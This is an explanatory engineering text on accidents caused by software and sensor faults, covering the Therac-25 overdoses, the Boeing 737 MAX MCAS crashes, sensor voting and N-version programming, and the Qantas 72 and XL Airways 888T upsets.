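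AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. Three weeks later the same operator corrected the same mistake while treating another patient, who also died. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The malfunction appeared only when the operator edited quickly, which takes practice, so a careful engineer typing slowly would never have seen it.

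### The counter at Yakima

On 17 January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment.

While the machine waited for set-up to finish, a routine ran repeatedly, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 each time. The software checked the turntable only when Class3 was not zero. Class3 was a single byte, which can hold nothing larger than 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero.

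| Pass | Value of Class3 | Turntable check | If the operator gives the "set" command now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 254 | Runs and finds the wrong position | The program waits |
| 255 | 255 | Runs and finds the wrong position | The program waits |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped | The program goes ahead, and the beam can fire |
| 257 | 1 | Runs and finds the wrong position | The program waits |

The software started its critical tasks every tenth of a second. If the routine ran once in each cycle, the software skipped the check for a tenth of a second every 25.6 seconds, and one "set" command in 256 would have come during that time. The actual risk of an overdose must have been lower, since the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Perhaps few treatments reached this step with the turntable in the wrong place, or the check was off for less than a full cycle.

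In Yakima the full 25 MeV electron beam came on with no target and no scanning, and struck the mirror. The patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads in two attempts, and he died in April from complications related to the overdose. The variable Class3 had overflowed, as a number in Ariane 5's software would nine years later. AECL repaired the program by setting Class3 to a fixed non-zero value on each pass.

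### The same fault on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 had the same bug that caused the Tyler accidents, but it injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had a Therac-20 that students used for training. Whenever a new class started, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week, then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same bug. The Therac-20's independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on.

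So the older machine's clean record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together. AECL reused some of the software in the Therac-25 but dropped many of the interlocks. Nobody had recorded the blown fuses as warnings about the software, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared these routines.

### Why it took six overdoses

Doses in the table are estimates, and some come from simulations on other machines.

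| Date | Place | Dose (rads) | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Told the physicist that an unscanned beam was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Blamed a switch on the turntable, without being able to make it fail |
| December 1985 | Yakima | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
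| 21 March 1986 | Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Suggested an electrical fault |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler | Up to 25,000 | Reproduced the fault after Hager explained how |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima | 8,000–10,000 | Found the counter fault after a week of checking hardware |

Operators had little reason to suspect an overdose. The machine measured dose with ion chambers, which collect the electric charge that radiation releases in a gas. The concentrated beam overwhelmed the chambers, so they gave a low reading. In Hamilton the display showed "no dose" after each of five attempts, and the operator kept pressing "P". Error messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose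 was virtually impossible.

The manufacturer, AECL, held a similar belief. In March 1983, it drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of causes. AECL gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, left out any that remained, and attributed computer mistakes to faulty chips and stray particles. The figures therefore covered only hardware failures and excluded the two software faults now known.

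After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the turntable switches and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL multiplied the failure probability of a switch, typically about 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. When a patient in Yakima developed burns in a striped pattern three months later, the hospital's physicist discounted the machine as the cause because of that figure. Looking for another explanation, the staff X-rayed her heating pad.

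In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that engineers should not assign probabilities to software flaws. She says that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, somebody had used a probability assessment to show that the accident could not happen. As an alternative, she offers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had lost no submarine under the programme in 54 years, after previously losing one about every three years. The programme changed much more than the use of probabilities, so its record doesn't prove her point. She is more convincing on the narrower claim that an analyst who knows enough about a bug to calculate its probability usually knows enough to fix it.

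Each hospital also knew only about its own case. Hager said that AECL staff told him in March 1986 that they knew of no other overexposures, although the company had investigated the Hamilton case and received a letter about Yakima. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries.

### What regulators required

In September 1985, an outside consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor on the turntable. That November, Canada's radiation protection bureau also asked for one, and asked that dose-rate malfunctions force a full reset. AECL cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three but did not install a sensor at that time, and four more overdoses followed.

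The sensor might not have prevented all of the accidents. It would probably have stopped the beam in Yakima in 1987, but in Tyler the turntable was in the right position for the corrected entry and the beam settings were wrong. Preventing that required hardware that compared the turntable position with the beam settings or measured the beam. The final repair plan of July 1987 included both, with an interlock that made sure the target and flattener were in place for X-rays and a circuit that shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse.

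The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the Therac-25 onto the market through a procedure for devices substantially equivalent to existing ones. It declared the machine defective in May 1986, and in February 1987 it told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment. AECL's manager conceded that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which hospitals did not yet have, would have prevented the last accident. In 1990, US law began to require hospitals, too, to report such incidents. In 2017, Leveson judged the FDA's response impressive but its later follow-through weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them.

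### Panama and Białystok

Interlocks on the treatment machine cannot catch a wrong instruction that looks normal. Staff at Panama's national cancer institute calculated how long to irradiate each patient with planning software that accepted at most four shielding blocks per beam. In August 2000 a doctor wanted five, and the physicists found that they could enter several blocks as one. Experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) that one way of doing this roughly doubled the treatment time. The software displayed no warning, and its diagram looked the same as for a correct entry.

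The institute treated 28 patients this way until March 2001. Eight had died by the time the IAEA's experts arrived, at least five of them probably from radiation. Nobody had calculated a treatment time by hand, which would have provided a safeguard outside the software. If a beam delivers 100 rads a minute, a 200-rad treatment takes two minutes, so a printout showing four would have stood out. The experts recommended hand calculations, detectors on patients' skin and on-screen warnings, and urged countries to make quality assurance programmes compulsory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) reminded hospitals to check that planned doses matched prescriptions but imposed no new requirement.

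Hardware can also fail unnoticed. In February 2001, an accelerator in Białystok, Poland, restarted after a power cut and overdosed five patients. The IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* explains that a fuse had failed in the dose monitor's power supply, so the dose rate rose while the display read low. The interlock that should have caught this had a broken diode. The IAEA's *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004) reports that rib samples from three patients indicated doses of up to 60 to 80 gray, or 6,000 to 8,000 rads. If nobody tests an interlock, it may stay broken for months, leaving the machine with only one of the two layers of protection its designers counted on.

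### Signs that a safeguard has moved inside

A reviewer can start by asking what would stop the machine if its program issued the worst command it could. The answer should name a part that works without the program. Other signs are easier to miss:

- A new model has fewer interlocks than the old one, and its designers cite the old model's safety record. They should show how often the old interlocks tripped, and why.
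- The hardware backup is still there, but only the software can trigger it. Leveson found this arrangement common in 2017.
- The check reads a variable that the program it is checking can overwrite.
- The instrument that should reveal the accident gives a reassuring reading when the accident overwhelms it.
- The hazard analysis has a box for the computer with a very small number in it and no explanation.
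- Operators can clear a safety stop with one key, and do so many times a day.
- Users have added their own interlocks. A clinic in Vancouver fitted one that checked the current in the electron gun, and AECL called it redundant.
- After an injury, the manufacturer changes the code and leaves the hardware as it was.

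## Rating the hazard of a malfunction: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

AECL removed interlocks from the Therac-25 because it did not expect the software to be dangerous. Aircraft makers have a formal procedure for deciding which functions need a backup, and it begins by rating the effect of each malfunction. On the 737 MAX, Boeing rated a malfunction of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function, as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". MCAS malfunctioned in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two resulting crashes killed 346 people.

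### How a rating shapes the design

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers ask, for each function, what would happen if it stopped working or worked when it shouldn't. Pilots may try the malfunction in a simulator. A fault's rating can depend on what the crew knows. In 2014, Boeing engineers noted that a failure of MCAS to activate when needed would be minor with a warning light and major without one.

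Engineers can choose, within limits, how much to rely on the pilots. They can assume that a trained crew will respond correctly within a few seconds, which keeps the aircraft simple, and crews do save aircraft this way. They can assume a slow or distracted crew when they rate the malfunction, which often means paying for more sensors and computers. Or they can make the function too weak to do much harm before anyone reacts, if it can still do its job.

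Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). A function that depends on one such sensor just meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition. It exceeds the hazardous limit by a factor of 100 and the catastrophic limit by a factor of 10,000, and it breaks the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If the function acts only when two independent sensors agree, both must fail together, and the probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁰ in any one hour. That figure holds only if someone finds a faulty sensor before the next flight.

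The major rating also meant that Boeing did not have to trace the effects of each part's failure or draw a fault tree for MCAS, according to findings by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, quoted by AirInsight. So if a rating is too low, engineers may skip the analysis that would have shown the error.

### What MCAS was for

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines did not fit under the 737's low wing, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At high angles of attack, they tended to push the nose up. In a wind-up turn, a tightening high-speed turn that test pilots fly for certification, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled, but the rules require a smooth feel. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these weren't enough, it added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabilizer to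 push the nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how the design of MCAS changed. MCAS originally activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load a pilot feels in a tight turn) were high, so a false angle-of-attack reading in a gentle climb would not have set it off. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

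In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. An aircraft can approach a slow stall without a high G-force, so Boeing removed high G-force as a condition for activating MCAS. Because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. After these changes, a false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

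The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and with less power, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the control column.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so on the MAX Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. The pilots' natural reaction to a falling nose therefore no longer stopped the nose-down trim.

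### What repeated activations add up to

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but this also reset it. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. The designers assumed that a pilot would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral.

In flight data from the KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, MCAS moved the stabilizer about 0.25 degrees a second. The stabilizer's position is measured in units of one degree on a scale of 17.1, where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. One activation moved it from 6.19 to 4.67 units in six seconds, and another from 5.4 to 3.4 in eight. The captain's switches took about eight seconds to bring it from 4.67 back to 6.27, or 0.2 degrees a second. To undo an activation, a pilot therefore had to trim for longer than MCAS had run.

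The table applies these rates to a pilot who trims for three seconds after each activation.

| Time | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First activation begins | 5.5 |
| 10 s | First activation ends | 3.0 |
| 13 s | Pilot has trimmed nose-up for 3 seconds | 3.6 |
| 18 s | Second activation begins | 3.6 |
| 28 s | Second activation ends | 1.1 |
| 31 s | Pilot has trimmed nose-up for 3 seconds | 1.7 |
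| 36 s | Third activation begins | 1.7 |
| 43 s | Stabilizer reaches the nose-down end of its scale | 0 |

At the original limit of 0.6 degrees, the same three seconds of trim would have fully cancelled each movement, so the larger limit made the repeated movements dangerous.

Boeing's staff came close to finding this problem. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, and another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Those at a meeting on 22 June concluded that false sensor data did not require a redesign, because other systems such as the stall warning would also react and the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. The other systems did react in both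 accidents, and their alarms made it harder for the crews to recognise the problem.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar emergency in which the trim motor won't stop. The checklist steps are to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot, cut power to the motor with two cutout switches, and turn the trim wheel by hand. According to the House committee, FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and complete the procedure within four seconds. A panel of international regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

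In a simulator in 2012, two Boeing pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn. One, with help from his colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The engineer who reported this asked whether to rate the malfunction catastrophic, assuming that not every pilot would react quickly enough. Boeing repeated the result in six versions of its internal MCAS documents between 2015 and 2018, where it called four seconds "typical" and rated the runaway hazardous, given training and teamwork. With only two pilots described, it's hard to know which reaction time was typical.

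At 0.25 degrees a second, the stabilizer moves 1 degree in four seconds and 2.5 degrees in ten. If the simulator used a similar rate, the slow pilot's runaway went at least as far as a single MCAS activation could after 2016. The comparison is rough, because the test used a high-speed turn and the 2.5-degree limit applied at low speeds, but it was a good reason to repeat the test when the limit changed.

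The rating stayed the same for several reasons. The bad result came from a manoeuvre that airline pilots hardly ever fly, and Boeing rated normal flight separately, as major. Boeing assumed that in normal flight the crew would notice the turning trim wheel, the heavier column or the change in flight path, and could hold the aircraft level with the column alone. It applied the same assumptions to all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing also treated repeated activations as no worse than one. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the ten-second result. The committee found that he also had not known that MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

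The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US accident investigation agency, reports that pilots re-evaluated the larger movement for Boeing in a motion simulator in March 2016 and kept the rating. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes the KNKT's finding that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's account.

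The NTSB found that in all of Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation, engineers made the stabilizer move but did not simulate a false sensor reading. A false reading would also have set off the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots in the simulator therefore did not have to identify several problems at once, as the airline crews did.

### Lion Air 610

The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it during refurbishment, and a mechanic's check after installation missed the mistake, according to the Indonesian findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The shop, Xtra Aerospace, disputes the FAA's conclusions about its work.

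On 28 October 2018, the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose-down trim began. They countered it several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout, which cut power to the trim motor. He returned them to normal, but the problem came back, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand with the manual wheel for the rest of the flight. Afterwards, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light, but he left the stick shaker and the cutout switches out of the aircraft's log.

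The next morning a different crew took off with the same sensor. Neither pilot knew about MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to let Boeing leave it out of the manual. The times below are local.

1. At 06:20:35, as the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker started. Within 40 seconds the crew also had a takeoff configuration warning, an autobrake light, and messages that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.
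2. At 06:21:37 the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond. He soon told the controller that they had a flight control problem.
3. At 06:22:33 the flaps were fully up, and the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps again and trimmed nose-up. With the flaps out, MCAS could not act.
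4. At 06:25:27 the flaps were up again, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.
5. Over the next five minutes MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming back while the first officer read the unreliable-airspeed checklist and answered calls about headings. They never used the cutout switches.
6. At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed for three seconds. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and took the stabilizer from 5.4 to 3.4 units.

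The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that two MCAS activations made the control column too heavy to move if the pilot did not counter them.

Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when its two angle-of-attack readings disagreed. The alert would have pointed to the faulty sensor, but the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. About a fifth of airlines had bought it, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

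### Ethiopian Airlines 302

In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive based on Boeing's advice. It listed the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches at cutout. It did not name MCAS.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The following sequence comes from the NTSB, which drew on the Ethiopian preliminary report.

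1. The captain's stick shaker started, the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and the master caution light came on.
2. When the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. Three seconds later the captain trimmed back part of the way.
3. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. This time he cancelled the whole movement but not what remained of the first.
4. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them, about 40 seconds after the first activation by the preliminary report's clock. MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer, but neither could the electric switches.
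5. The captain still had to pull hard to keep the nose up. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and reported that it wasn't working.
6. About 32 seconds before impact, two short bursts of electric trim showed that someone had restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft dived.

The trim wheel probably failed the pilots because of the loads on the tail. The wheel turns the stabilizer through cables and a jackscrew, so the pilots have to overcome the force of the air by hand. That force grows roughly with the square of speed. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft had reached about 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, where the force is almost twice what it is at 250 knots. Pulling back on the column adds to the load, because the raised elevators press the tail down while the pilots are trying to tilt the stabilizer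 the other way. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing advised that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column before cutting power to the trim motor, but a crew had to remember the order of these steps while the column was shaking.

Investigators later disagreed about how much the crew's actions contributed. For the rating, it matters more that three crews faced the same malfunction and responded in three different ways, none within four seconds.

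### The 2020 redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after ordering changes. EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, approved it in January 2021, when it issued its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

| Original assumption | Change |
|---|---|
| One sensor is enough for a function whose malfunction is only major | MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much |
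| Repeated activations are no worse than one | MCAS acts once per high-angle event and cannot act again until the angle has fallen |
| Pilots can always hold the nose up with the column | The software limits the stabilizer's movement so that the column alone is enough |
| The active flight computer will not send a wrong trim command | The two flight computers check each other's commands |
| Pilots will recognise the malfunction among other alerts | Every MAX displays the sensor-disagreement message, and Boeing rewrote the checklists |
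| Pilots need not know about MCAS | Manuals describe it, and pilots train in a simulator before flying the MAX |

The first three changes help most because they make a quick reaction less important. If the sensors disagree, MCAS does not activate, and if it acts wrongly for some other reason, a pilot who reacts slowly can still control the aircraft. With training alone, the design would still have depended on every crew diagnosing the problem correctly.

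Boeing also had to explain its ratings better. In 2019 it wrote a document showing how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fit together, and how a separate analysis working up from individual failures verified them (Technical Advisory Board, 2022). The board, which reviewed the redesign, accepted the document and also asked for the final MCAS fault trees.

On a redesigned MAX, a false angle-of-attack reading can still start the stick shaker and the disagreement messages, so a crew may have to sort out several alerts caused by one broken part. European rules let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The NTSB was also concerned that the makers of other aircraft may have assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a malfunction. It recommended that the FAA require those makers to reconsider their hazard assessments,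 taking into account every alert that a failure could produce.

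## Guarding against false sensor data: redundancy and Qantas 72

The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they disagree, which is safe because pilots can finish a flight without it. On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into commands to the control surfaces. Their software needs an angle of attack throughout the flight, so designers have to decide which reading it should use when sensors differ. If they choose badly, one broken sensor can cause the software to push the nose down even though the other sensors are working normally.

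### Ways to combine several readings

Suppose the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and one sensor reports 50. With two sensors, the computer can detect the disagreement but not which reading is wrong. With three, it can use a majority vote to reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. Designers must then decide how far apart readings have to be, and for how long, before the computer rejects one. Limits that are too tight will make it reject good sensors in gusty air, while limits that are too loose will let it use bad ones.

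A simpler rule is to take the median, or middle value. If the sensors read 2.0, 2.2 and 50 degrees, the median is 2.2, while the average is 18.1, which could indicate a stall. The median needs no limit or timer, so a false spike from one sensor can't get through, however brief or frequent.

Neither voting nor the median helps if two sensors are wrong in the same way. One defence is to build the channels differently. Airbus gave the A320 two types of main flight-control computer, from different makers and with different processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which run different programs. The main flight computers on Boeing's 777 use three kinds of processor but a single program, compiled with three different compilers. That protects against faults in a processor or compiler but not against a mistake in the program.

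Another defence is to check sensor readings against physics. For example, an aircraft cruising level in still air with its nose 2 degrees up can't have an angle of attack of 50 degrees.

| Arrangement | One reading is wrong | Two readings agree on a wrong value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, compared | Detected, but not which one | If there are only two, undetected | The function has to be able to switch off |
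| Three channels that vote | Rejected | The correct reading is rejected | Depends on well-chosen limits and timers |
| Median of three | Ignored | The wrong value is used | Gives no warning unless a separate check does |
| Dissimilar channels | As above | As above, but less likely | More to develop, test and maintain |
| Comparison with physics | Can be identified | Can be detected | May reject correct readings if the model is wrong |

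Comparing sensor readings with physics covers the most cases, but it needs inputs that don't come from the suspect unit. It can also reject correct data, as the Hakuto-R lander did with a radar height over a crater rim.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose each of three channels fails at random once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that two channels fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure condition.

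Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures are common-mode failures, caused by a power fault or a maintenance mistake, for example. These occur at a rate of 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, per hour. That is about 170 times the rate calculated for independent failures, so it is effectively the system's failure rate. The system now meets the limit for a major failure condition but not for a hazardous one.

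| Channels | Failures that defeat the vote | All failures independent | 5 percent share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Any two | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Five | Any three | 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Adding two channels would make the system 3,000 times more reliable if the channels failed independently, but it brings no improvement in practice because some failures affect all of them at once. Cutting the share of such failures from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce the system's failure rate fivefold, so engineers gain more by separating the channels than by adding more.

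The figures also depend on all three channels working at the start of every hour. If a failed channel can go unnoticed for 100 hours, the average rate for two independent failures rises from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The 5 percent is an assumption, and it is hard to measure because common-mode failures are rare.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Copies of a program share its mistakes, as the copies in Ariane 5's two navigation units did. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists proposed having separate teams write programs to the same specification, then running them all and using the majority result. This approach is called N-version programming. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, engineers could calculate the chance of several programs failing at once by multiplying their individual failure probabilities, as with hardware.

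In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

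The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered a theoretical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000. In general, the probability that two versions both fail is the square of the average failure probability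 plus the variance of difficulty across the inputs.

Algirdas Avižienis, whose group at UCLA had developed N-version programming, objected that the experiment did not follow the method properly. The acceptance test was light, and he argued that a rigorous process would have removed many shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not concluded that diverse software was useless. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, Les Hatton (1997) used their data to argue that several versions could be more reliable than one carefully written version.

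A system that took a majority vote among three of the 27 versions would have failed, on average, about 37 times in a million, which is 19 times better than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been several hundred times better than a single version. Developing several different versions can therefore be worth the cost, but an engineer who multiplies their failure probabilities will greatly overstate the benefit. Critics of the experiment never showed that the multiplication is safe, but Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) showed that if teams are forced to use different methods, their versions could in theory fail together less often than independent versions would, provided that inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. AI models can also share mistakes if they learn from similar data.

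### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which measure airspeed, angle of attack, attitude and other quantities, began sending false values, and the aircraft pitched down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling. The facts below come mainly from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011). Times are in UTC.

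1. At 04:40:26, in cruise at 37,000 feet, unit 1 started sending brief false values, or spikes, on all its flight parameters. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. The other two units worked normally throughout.
2. At 04:42:27, the flight-control computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds. The nose dropped to about 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet.
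3. At 04:45:08 they did so again, less violently. The aircraft lost about 400 feet.
4. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, at 05:32.

At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The computers had three angle-of-attack readings, two of them correct, yet they used the wrong one. They normally averaged readings 1 and 2, one from each side of the fuselage, instead of taking the median of all three, because sideslip (air meeting the nose slightly from one side) can make sensors on the left and right read differently. They used all three readings to check for consistency. If reading 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. According to FlightGlobal,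 the flaw was that the computers treated a spike that came after the 1.2 seconds had expired as valid data.

The table shows how this could happen. Its angles are invented, and it leaves out any further smoothing by the software.

| Time | Reading 1 | Readings 2 and 3 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2° | 2° | 2° (average of 1 and 2) |
| 0.1 s | 50° (spike) | 2° | 2° (stored) |
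| 0.5 s | 2° | 2° | 2° (stored) |
| 1.3 s | 50° (second spike) | 2° | 26° (average of 1 and 2) |

A single spike did no harm, and neither did two spikes at most intervals, but two spikes at the wrong interval made the computers behave as if the aircraft were about to stall. A post in the pilots' forum thread *AF447* reproduces what appears to be Airbus's explanation to the investigators. The elevators moved 10 degrees, 4 from the stall-protection software and 6 from a function that counters a tendency of the nose to rise. According to Airbus, this was close to the worst the flaw could produce.

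The spikes probably arose because the unit's processor labeled another quantity's value as an angle of attack. The investigators did not find out why. They examined software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. They had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy atmospheric particle had struck a chip. The unit's self-tests could not detect this kind of fault in its air data, so it marked the spikes as valid and sent them to the computers.

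Airbus had designed the algorithm in 1991 and 1992 and checked it with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. None of these exposed the flaw, because the engineers had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. Airbus also studied how the size, length and frequency of spikes could affect other measurements, and reviewed the software on the A320 and A380, according to the ATSB.

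The investigators rated the outcome hazardous, not catastrophic, and considered the design within the permitted probability because this was the only such event in 28 million flight hours. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, under the limit of 10⁻⁷, but a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were twice the limit, there would still be a 2 to 3 percent chance of seeing at most one event in 28 million hours, so the record makes compliance likely without proving it. The flaw was also a design mistake, so it had no random failure rate of its own. The faulty unit had already sent spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006, two years earlier, without causing an upset.

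### When the wrong sensors win the vote

Unlike on Qantas 72, most of the angle-of-attack readings on XL Airways Germany flight 888T were wrong. The Airbus A320 was on a check flight near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. All seven people on board died. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water some days earlier without covering the sensors. Water got inside two of the three and froze during the cruise, and both stuck at nearly the same small angle.

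The two frozen sensors agreed, so the computers rejected the third, which was working. At about 3,000 feet, much too low for such a test, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate that the software would prevent a stall. The protection did not activate because the computers were using a false low angle of attack. By the time the stall warning sounded, the automatic trim had tilted the stabilizer far nose-up. The software then changed to a simpler mode without automatic trim, and the crew did not trim by hand. When they applied full thrust, the nose rose, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea.

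The voting software worked as designed. Its designers assumed that two sensors would not fail in the same way at the same time, but one careless wash made both fail together. Another identical sensor might well have frozen too. Checking the readings against physics could have revealed the fault, because an aircraft flying level and slowing down with its nose rising must have a growing angle of attack, and the two sensors showed no change.

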